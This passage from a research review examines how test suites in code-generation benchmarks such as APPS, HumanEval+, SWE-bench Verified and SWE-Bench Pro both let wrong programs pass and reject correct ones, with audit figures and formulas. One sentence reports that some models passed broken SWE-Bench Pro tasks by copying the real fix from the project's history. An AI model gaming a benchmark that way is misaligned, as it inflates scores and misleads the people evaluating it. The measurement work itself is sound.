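independent ones. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. If a single test catches a wrong program with probability $p$, the share of wrong programs caught levels off at about $1 - (1-p)^{1/\rho}$. With $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, for example, no number of tests is worth more than ten independent ones, and detection levels off at about 89%.

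The formula is only a rule of thumb, since unlimited random inputs would eventually catch any bug that the input generator can trigger. But Ma and colleagues did observe the flattening on problems from the contest site AtCoder, where 100 random tests caught 83% of wrong submissions and the last few dozen added little.

Too few test cases inflate scores most on problems with yes-or-no answers. A wrong program is unlikely to print 48,213 by luck, but it has a good chance of printing YES when the answer is YES. If both answers are equally common, a problem with two tests will have the same expected output for both half the time, and a program that always prints that output will pass without reading the input.

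### One check, two error rates

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues checked for false passes on APPS by reading every program from GPT-Neo, their best model, that had passed a problem with only two or three test cases. Of the 12 programs that passed problems with two tests, 8 were wrong, compared with 1 of the 6 that passed problems with three.

They nevertheless reported error rates below 1%. For the two-test problems, they calculated

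$$\frac{8}{890 - 4} = 0.9\%.$$

GPT-Neo solved 4 of the 890 two-test problems, and 8 of its 886 wrong programs also passed the tests. The false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, is correctly calculated from those last two numbers. But someone reading the score needs to know the share of passing programs that are wrong, which was 8 out of 12, or 67%. The model appeared to solve 1.35% of the two-test problems but solved only 0.45%, so its score was three times its true value.

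The two rates are related by a simple formula. If a share $a$ of all programs is correct, every correct program passes, and the false-pass rate is $f$, then

$$\text{score} = a + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{share of wrong passes} = \frac{(1-a)f}{a + (1-a)f}.$$

The next table keeps the false-pass rate at the 0.9% found for two-test problems and changes only the share of correct programs.

| Programs that are correct | Score | Share of wrong passes |
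|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 1.35% | 67% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 0.1% |

When almost every program is wrong, the wrong ones that pass the tests can outnumber the correct ones, even if they are a tiny fraction of all the wrong programs. Inflation is therefore worst for weak models and hard problems, where researchers often look for the first signs of progress.

GPT-Neo's score of 1.12% on 5,000 problems corresponds to 56 passes. If Hendrycks and colleagues checked the same set of answers, the nine false passes were about one-sixth of that total, not counting any on problems with more tests. The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks built from whole software projects, such as SWE-bench, and to database query benchmarks.

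### Repeated attempts turn rare errors into common ones

Pass@k gives wrong programs $k$ chances to pass. On a problem that the model cannot solve at all, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

With a false-pass rate of 1%, the chance that at least one wrong program passes the tests is about 10% for ten wrong attempts and 63% for a hundred. With a thousand, the problem almost certainly counts as solved.

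This calculation assumes that the false-pass rate is the same on every problem. Suppose one problem in ten has poor tests with a false-pass rate of 10%, and the rest have perfect tests. The average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts would give false credit on only about 10% of unsolvable problems. Predicting the inflation of pass@100 therefore requires knowing how false passes are distributed across problems as well as their average rate.

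*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives direct evidence from heavy sampling. DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming contests and created the CodeContests dataset to train and test it. For each dataset in the table, the developers took 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Attempts per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
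|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | Not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The fourth column shows the share of passing programs that were wrong, though the paper calls these figures false-positive rates. Each figure is rough because it comes from 50 programs. The true value could be between about 18% and 45% for HumanEval's 30%, and anything up to about 14% for the 4%. The figures also describe one small model after many attempts, so subtracting 30% from another model's HumanEval score would be a mistake. APPS had a higher share of wrong passes than HumanEval despite having almost three times as many tests per problem, probably because its problems are harder and the model had 50 times as many attempts.

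For the final version of CodeContests, the developers created new inputs by changing existing ones, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also kept only validation and test problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs among those tests, so that a program that always prints YES could no longer pass.

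These steps nearly eliminated wrong answers, but 42% of the passing programs, though correct, were still too slow for the contest's limits. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied the test problems, does not display tests longer than about 400 characters. Small changes to a short input produce another short input, which may be why the new tests rarely exposed slow programs.

### EvalPlus: eighty times as many tests

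*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) enlarged HumanEval's test suite and regraded 26 models. One HumanEval problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's answer sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests had results such as [2, 3, 4], and Python happens to list a small set of such small numbers in ascending order, so the program passed. It fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

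Their system, EvalPlus, finds such inputs in three steps:

1. It shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for difficult new ones. This gives about 30 inputs per problem.
2. It makes small random changes to these inputs according to their type. A whole number goes up or down by one, for instance, and a list loses, repeats or gains an item. Valid results join the pool for further changes, until there are about 1,000 new inputs.
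3. It runs the reference solution and the model's program on every input, and marks the program as wrong if any output differs.

The random changes can produce invalid inputs, such as a negative length. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote conditions such as `n > 0` for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded inputs that violated them. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The 9.6 is higher than Chen and colleagues' 7.7 mainly because Liu and colleagues counted each random input as a separate test in four problems that compare outputs on about a hundred random inputs each.

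The third step relies on the reference solution being correct. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions (11%) and rewrote all 164. One date-checking solution was missing a pair of brackets, so it rejected December 31. The original tests had not exposed the error.

The next table shows results for seven models, each of which generated one program per problem. The last two columns are calculated from the scores, counting a program as wrong if it fails HumanEval+, the enlarged test suite.

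| Model (2022–2023) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Wrong among passes | Passes among wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 145 (14%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 120 (13%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 120 (12%) | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 117 (6%) | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 of 56 (14%) | 8 of 116 (7%) |
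| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 of 26 (23%) | 6 of 144 (4%) |
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 14.6% | 12.8% | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 of 143 (2%) |

GPT-4's score fell by 12.2 percentage points with more test cases. Liu and colleagues also report reductions of up to 28.9% for pass@100, but these are percentages of the original score, not percentage points.

The false-pass rate in the last column depends on the model as well as the tests. Only 2% of SantaCoder's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. A weak model's mistakes are often so bad that any test catches them, while a strong model is more likely to miss a single unusual case. The APPS arithmetic above holds the false-pass rate fixed, so a much smaller share of a better model's passing programs are wrong. Here the rate rose with ability, and for most of these models between 12% and 14% of passing programs were wrong.

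Liu and colleagues also report that some models changed rank. WizardCoder and Phind-CodeLlama, both fine-tuned versions of the open model CodeLlama, were no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on HumanEval+. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because WizardCoder's new lead is only two problems out of 164, and Phind-CodeLlama went from three problems behind to six ahead.

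Liu and colleagues also estimated pass@1 from random samples, which reduces the luck of grading a single program. By this measure, ChatGPT stayed ahead of WizardCoder on HumanEval+, at 62.5% to 54.5%, and Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests. This comparison isn't quite fair to ChatGPT, which they sampled only at a temperature of 0.8, a high setting for pass@1. Uneven inflation can reverse the ranking of two close models, as the scores of ChatGPT and Phind-CodeLlama suggest by falling by different amounts, but these particular reversals could be due to chance or the sampling method.

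The developers later added tests to MBPP in the same way. They started from a version that the original authors had checked by hand, kept 399 of its problems, and raised the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*.

### Are weaker models' passes less reliable?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the enlarged suites to study what happens when a model keeps trying until a program passes. They drew at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family. When a sample passed the original tests, they also ran it on the larger suite. On both benchmarks, the share of passing samples that were actually wrong rose almost linearly as models got weaker.

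The EvalPlus scores show no such clear trend. GPT-4 and StarCoder both had a share of 14%, although GPT-4 solved far more problems. This is probably because the two studies weight problems differently. Suppose a weak model passes an easy problem on half its attempts, always correctly, and a hard problem on 1% of its attempts, always wrongly. With one attempt at each, only about 2% of its passes are wrong. If it keeps trying until it passes both, half of its final answers are wrong. Repeated sampling gives hard problems the same weight as easy ones, and a weak model's passes are least reliable on hard problems.

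Stroebl and colleagues conclude from this that if a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's programs that pass the tests, no number of attempts will let the weak model catch up. More attempts can produce a program that passes, but they cannot show whether it is correct. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests for those problems could remove much of it.

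They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a false pass does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and set a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, accepting a passing program is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of being correct. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, because the problems that need many attempts are the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. For a weak model and a high penalty, the best choice was sometimes to make no attempts.

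These models are now old, and newer ones score too high on the same problems to be compared easily. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested six models. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 2 of 164 HumanEval problems and 11 of the 378 problems in a version of MBPP, but it failed 54 of 175 on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems. Harder sets like LiveCodeBench are therefore now more useful for telling models apart.

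False passes remain common on LiveCodeBench. Ma and colleagues submitted model-written programs that had passed its hidden tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own test suites. Of these programs, 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems failed LeetCode's tests. The higher rate on hard problems is expected from the APPS arithmetic, because correct programs are scarcer on hard problems.

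### Choosing tests that catch more

The EvalPlus study also contains a useful result about choosing tests. Liu and colleagues reduced the enlarged suite to an average of 16.1 tests per problem, and GPT-4's score was 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full suite. Most of the benefit therefore came from a small number of well-chosen tests. They compared three ways of choosing them, always keeping the original tests:

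| How the extra tests were chosen | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval, no extra tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| To run every branch of the reference solution | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| To catch small deliberate errors in the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| To catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 78.0% |

The first method is branch coverage, which requires the tests to take both outcomes of every condition. The second is mutation testing, which creates altered copies of a correct program, for example by changing `<` to `≤`, and measures how many of them fail at least one test. Developers also use "mutation" for EvalPlus's changes to test inputs, which is a different technique. Real wrong programs were the best guide of the three, and the comparison was fair because Liu and colleagues left out programs written by the model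 being graded.

Recent projects for competitive programming also check their tests against real submissions. *CodeContests+* (2025) improves the CodeContests tests and compares the old and new versions on 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. It reports the share of correct submissions that the tests accept and the share of incorrect ones that they reject. The rejection share is one minus the false-pass rate for those submissions. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs that break contest solutions, and measures how often the agent succeeds.

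Difficult inputs must also be valid under the problem statement. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a generator that produces many kinds of input to catch wrong and slow programs, and a separate validator that removes invalid inputs. Without the validator, a correct program could fail on an input it never had to handle.

### How many wrong programs do the best tests catch?

Ma and colleagues measure a test suite in two ways. The detection rate is the average share of wrong programs that fail at least one test. The stricter measure, verifier accuracy, is the share of problems on which the suite catches every known wrong program. They apply both measures to 270 contest problems, which have an average of 41 wrong human submissions each. Every method is allowed 50 tests per problem.

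| Method | Detection rate | Every wrong program caught |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain: a model writes inputs and expected outputs | 68.3% | 11.9% of problems |
| EvalPlus | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA, Ma and colleagues' own method | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA gives a language model ten correct human solutions to a problem, along with failed submissions that their programmers later corrected. The model looks for special cases that the correct solutions handle and the failed ones miss, then writes scripts that generate inputs to test them. A correct solution computes the expected outputs. Since the benchmark also consists of human submissions, it contains the kind of error SAGA was designed to find.

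The two columns together imply that SAGA's tests are very reliable on some problems and poor on others. If the tests caught each of 41 wrong submissions independently with a probability of 90.6%, they would catch all 41 on only about 2% of problems, but they did so on 33%. Repeated sampling would therefore inflate scores mainly on the problems with poor tests.

On 101 AtCoder problems shared with LiveCodeBench, SAGA's tests raised the detection rate from 78.9% to 93.4%. With these tests, the models' average pass@1 fell by 9.6% in relative terms, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B swapped places in the ranking.

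A detection rate depends on the wrong programs as well as the tests. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, point out that most collections of wrong submissions contain many copies of the same easy mistake. A suite can catch all of those, miss the rare mistakes and still score well. They therefore represent the results for each problem as a matrix, with a row for each wrong program, a column for each test, and a 1 wherever the program fails the test. Suppose, for example, that there are four wrong programs and four tests:

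| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and D fail the same tests, so one of them is redundant. The column for test 2 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 4. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows, or equally of its columns, that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Here the rank is 3, and tests 1, 3 and 4 form an independent set.

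A set of independent tests as large as the rank catches every wrong program that the full suite catches. If a program passes every test in the set, its row has a 0 in each of those columns. Every other column is a combination of them, so the rest of the row is also 0 and the program passes the full suite. Fewer tests than the rank may be enough. In the example, tests 2 and 3 alone catch all four programs. The argument covers only the programs and tests in the matrix, so the set may miss a new kind of mistake.

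Luo and colleagues used this idea to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for methods of generating tests. For each problem, they removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, then chose a number of wrong programs equal to the rank, keeping the overlap between their failed tests as small as possible. This left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the submissions they started with.

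The best combination, Claude 4 with a 2025 method called HardTests, caught 63% of the wrong programs. On a sample of 100 problems, a method modelled on LiveCodeBench's caught nearly all the wrong programs in an unfiltered collection but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Neither figure shows the false-pass rate to expect when grading a model, because the unfiltered collection has too many trivial mistakes and TC-Bench deliberately leaves most of them out. A strong model's wrong programs may be more like those in TC-Bench, if the pattern in the EvalPlus scores still holds.

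### Tests written by models

Many of these methods use a language model to write tests, and the model may overlook the same cases when it writes tests as when it writes programs. Ma and colleagues found that model-written programs for AtCoder problems did much better on tests from the same model than on the official tests. They also found that the models' errors were much more alike than human errors, and that tests aimed at typical model errors missed many human ones.

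The LeetCode comparison shows that LiveCodeBench's tests, whose inputs come from generators written by a model, also missed many errors in model-written programs. These misses affect model scores, whereas missing errors in human-written programs would matter little if the tests were used only to grade models.

Models are also unreliable at working out the expected output. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, no method without access to a correct solution caught more than 36% of the wrong programs in TC-Bench. Often more than half of the tests these methods produced were wrong, meaning that at least one correct program failed each of them.

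In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the wrong program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if its expected output is also right, so that the test fails. They collected 73,785 wrong programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and removed those whose faults were triggered by at least a quarter of the available tests. From the rest they kept each model's hardest fault on each problem, 6,066 in all.

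They then picked model-written tests at random until the chosen set matched the full pool on statement coverage (how many statements the tests run), branch coverage or mutation testing. These sets triggered 33%, 39% and 32% of the faults respectively, but detected only 1% to 2%. The models had been given the faulty program when generating the tests, and the tests often used its behavior as the expected behavior. Giving the models only the task description raised the detection rate by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

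An execution-based benchmark with a sound reference solution avoids most of this loss because it can compute the expected output for any input, so its detection rate is close to the triggering rate. Even then, a suite with coverage as high as the whole pool of tests would miss more than 60% of these hard faults.

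## When do test cases reject correct programs?

Test cases can also be too strict. A test that requires something the task description leaves open may falsely reject a correct program. MBPP includes its tests in the prompt, but benchmarks built from whole software projects hide theirs from the model, and several audits in 2026 found that these hidden tests often reject correct work.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug fix into a task

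SWE-bench (2023) is a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and here it contains tests along with the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how a task works:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.
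2. It edits the code to resolve the issue. Programmers call such a set of edits a patch.
3. The grading program runs the fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code and passed after the developers' own fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
4. It also runs the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after that fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

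A patch must pass both sets of tests. Most entrants are agents, which are systems in which a model reads files, runs commands and revises its edits over many steps.

The developers wrote the fail-to-pass tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, and had no reason to allow for others. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` parameter and asked whether he was missing something. A programmer could reasonably respond by making the parameter work. The developers decided to phase it out instead, and their test requires a warning whose wording they settled while discussing the pull request. The model can't see that discussion, but to pass, its warning must exactly match the wording in the reference solution.

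OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's developers to remove such tasks. It hired 93 Python programmers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave a rating of 2 or more on either question, or if they reported another major problem. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to the issue text in 38.3%, and the process removed 68.3% of the tasks overall. OpenAI built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

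In 2024, GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase could have come from the review leaving a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed tasks that were impossible to pass.

### Two correct fixes that fail

The review missed many tasks. By early 2026 the best scores on Verified were improving slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI ran an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. The audit, published in February as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), includes two examples of how a correct fix can fail.

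The task pylint-4551 concerns a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The tool ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds, and the issue asks for them to appear in the diagram. The developers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
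```

The name `get_annotation` appears nowhere in the issue. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, or inside an existing function, Python stops at this line with an import error. None of the tests in the file run, so even a patch that draws correct diagrams fails.

In sympy-18199, the tests check more than the task describes. The function `nthroot_mod` finds the values of $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The task describes a bug in which the function misses the root $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. But the pull request that fixed this bug resolved three issues, and it also made the function work when $p$ is not prime. SWE-bench took the task description from only one of the three issues and the tests from the whole pull request. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root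 correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI calls tests like pylint's "narrow" because they accept only one way of writing the fix, and tests like sympy's "wide" because they cover extra functionality. The audit covered the 138 of the 500 problems that o3, OpenAI's 2025 model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any defect they reported. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138, with narrow tests in 35.5%, wide tests in 18.8% and other defects in 5.1%. OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the detailed results also include faults in the problem descriptions.

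The 59.4% applies to a sample of problems that models failed, not to the whole benchmark. A model can fail a problem because it is hard or because its tests are unfair, so unfair tests are more common in this sample than in the benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise treats the audit as evidence of how grading goes wrong, not of how often. If the audit's reviewers were right, 82 of the audited problems have defects, which is at least 16% of the full 500 even if the 362 problems outside the audit have none.

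### How many tasks have tests that are too strict?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems in Verified are flawed. It based this partly on the fact that project maintainers had accepted every fix in the benchmark. Their acceptance shows that the reference solutions are good, but it is little evidence that the tests would accept a different correct solution.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for every task in the benchmark and asked whether all reasonable correct fixes would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models predicted that at least one such fix would fail. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method identified 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those that seemed fine. These were fairly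 clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks may be lower.

The models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public entries solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries solved. OpenAI's figure of 59.4%, which comes from problems that one model failed at least sometimes, falls between the two.

Flagged tasks can still be solved, because a model can guess the detail that the tests require, infer it from the surrounding code or reproduce it from its training data. The top 30 entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Difficulty explains only part of this gap. The models flagged harder tasks more often, but among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, the entries' solve rate was still more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks.

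A low success rate can't show that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded the patches. They told Claude Opus 5.5 to remove only the test requirements that the issue didn't specify. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code, pass on the developers' fix, and accept every patch that had passed before. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 61% passed the loosened tests.

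Loosening any test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. They read some of the patches for these tasks, and most fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong for the same reason, so Aggarwal and Hu treat that figure as an upper bound on the share of correct patches.

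Some rejections are clearly unfair. The pylint-4661 issue is a request to follow a standard that puts the program's data in `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the folder for cached files. None of the top 30 entries passed this test, but all 30 passed once it accepted other folders.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its repairs

After its February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from public and private projects. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its fixes are larger, averaging 107 lines across four files. Each task has a human-written description with a list of requirements and the names of new functions, so a model should have to guess less than in SWE-bench.

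In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents ran the tests and examined failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

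Tests that are too strict can make correct patches fail, as can descriptions that leave out requirements or point to the wrong behavior. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature let incomplete patches pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main defect in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' count of defective tasks falls to about 25% of the benchmark and the agents' to 23%. The two reviews therefore nearly agreed on how many tasks could reject correct patches, and differed mainly on how many had weak tests.

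The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task where the instructions call for one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. But the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some had got around the problem by copying the real fix from the project's stored history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

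Scale AI published a repaired version in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
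| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task becomes too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total of 480 is about twice what OpenAI found, but about half of those are faults in the grading program or its environment. For instance, some grading programs ran a project's entire test suite and ran out of memory. The top two rows, which are closer to OpenAI's idea of an unfair task, add up to 156 tasks, or 21%.

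A test that requires something unstated can be fixed by loosening the test, as Aggarwal and Hu did, or by adding the missing requirement to the task description, as Dan and colleagues did. One of Dan and colleagues' tasks was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led models to report the folder name `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No system solved the task until engineers added that the program should drop the extension, after which all five systems they tried solved it. Dan and colleagues discarded a task if its test depended on how the original fix was written, because stating the requirement would have given the answer away.

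An engineer who had never seen the original task or its fix checked each new description by solving the task from the text alone. The description went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for false rejection, although a single engineer could happen to make the same choices as the original developer.

### Wrong patches that pass the same tests

The tests in these benchmarks can also be too weak. In 2024 Aleithan and colleagues read 251 patches that a GPT-4 agent wrote for the original SWE-bench. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), they found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests, and that in 32.67% of cases the issue text contained the solution.

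*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests, and the researchers read the results whenever a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values in `x` and `y`. The original test had values missing from both at once. One patch removed missing values from each list separately, so when only `x` had a gap, the lists ended up with different lengths and the patch failed. The new tests exposed weak coverage in 26 Verified tasks. The study also found that the program that reads the test results had counted some failed patches as passes. Together these problems had hidden 345 wrong patches in Verified and Lite, a 300-task version of SWE-bench.

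Coverage is also weak because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on three agents' passing patches. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

PatchDiff uses a language model to generate tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found a difference in behavior between the agent's patch and the developers' fix for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one sympy task, the program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so the program accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

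A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix can still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behavior that differed. For example, one issue describes an error when saving a figure. The agent's patch and the developers' fix both prevent the error, but only the developers' fix keeps the drawing surface available after the figure is loaded again, and the issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

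If only the clear errors are counted, an estimated 11% of all passing patches were wrong and scores were about six points too high. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. Much of the disagreement about these benchmarks concerns such undecided cases. Researchers may disagree about whether a test of unspecified behavior is a necessary check or an unfair requirement.

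*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate. It used GPT-5 to write tests for code near each fix, then to invent plausible but wrong patches and write tests that would catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading entries on Verified. The best entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of these rejections may be wrong. When the researchers inspected the new tests by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the details of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, and that the share of correct patches the tests reject could be quite different. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15%.

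The paper's main example is also open to dispute. It is an issue requesting that Django, a web framework, pass a database password to another program in a new way that accepts only text. The new test supplies a password that isn't text, and 25 patches fail because, unlike the developers' fix, they don't convert it. But the issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention such passwords, and a programmer could reasonably expect a password to be text.

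Newer benchmarks have the same difficulty. *DeepSWE* replaced SWE-Bench Pro in one widely used index of coding agents in June 2026. *TestJack* (2026) finds that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one requirement that the prompt doesn't state and that most passing models skip. The official tests may not check these requirements, so they don't necessarily reject correct patches now, but they could if someone strengthened them by copying the reference solution's behavior.

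### What project maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, can judge a patch without relying on tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three Verified projects review 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them, although all 47 had entered the projects years before. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%.

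After this adjustment, maintainers would have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests. Maintainers also rejected patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests aren't meant to measure, so a rejected patch wasn't necessarily wrong. A passing patch counts as a false pass only if maintainers rejected it for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code. METR adds that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review.

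METR also looked for false rejections by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one issue. This seems to contradict Aggarwal and Hu, but the sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample of this size, the true share of issues with valid patches could have been as high as 18%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard, accepting only patches that were good enough to merge. They rejected many patches that passed the tests, and a third of the human-written ones.

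### Which error is larger?

The formula for false passes in the previous section assumed that every correct program passes. If the tests reject a share $r$ of correct programs, it becomes

$$\text{score} = a(1-r) + (1-a)f,$$

where $a$ is the share of programs that are correct and $f$ is the false-pass rate. The two errors cancel out when $ar = (1-a)f$, or

$$a = \frac{f}{f+r}.$$

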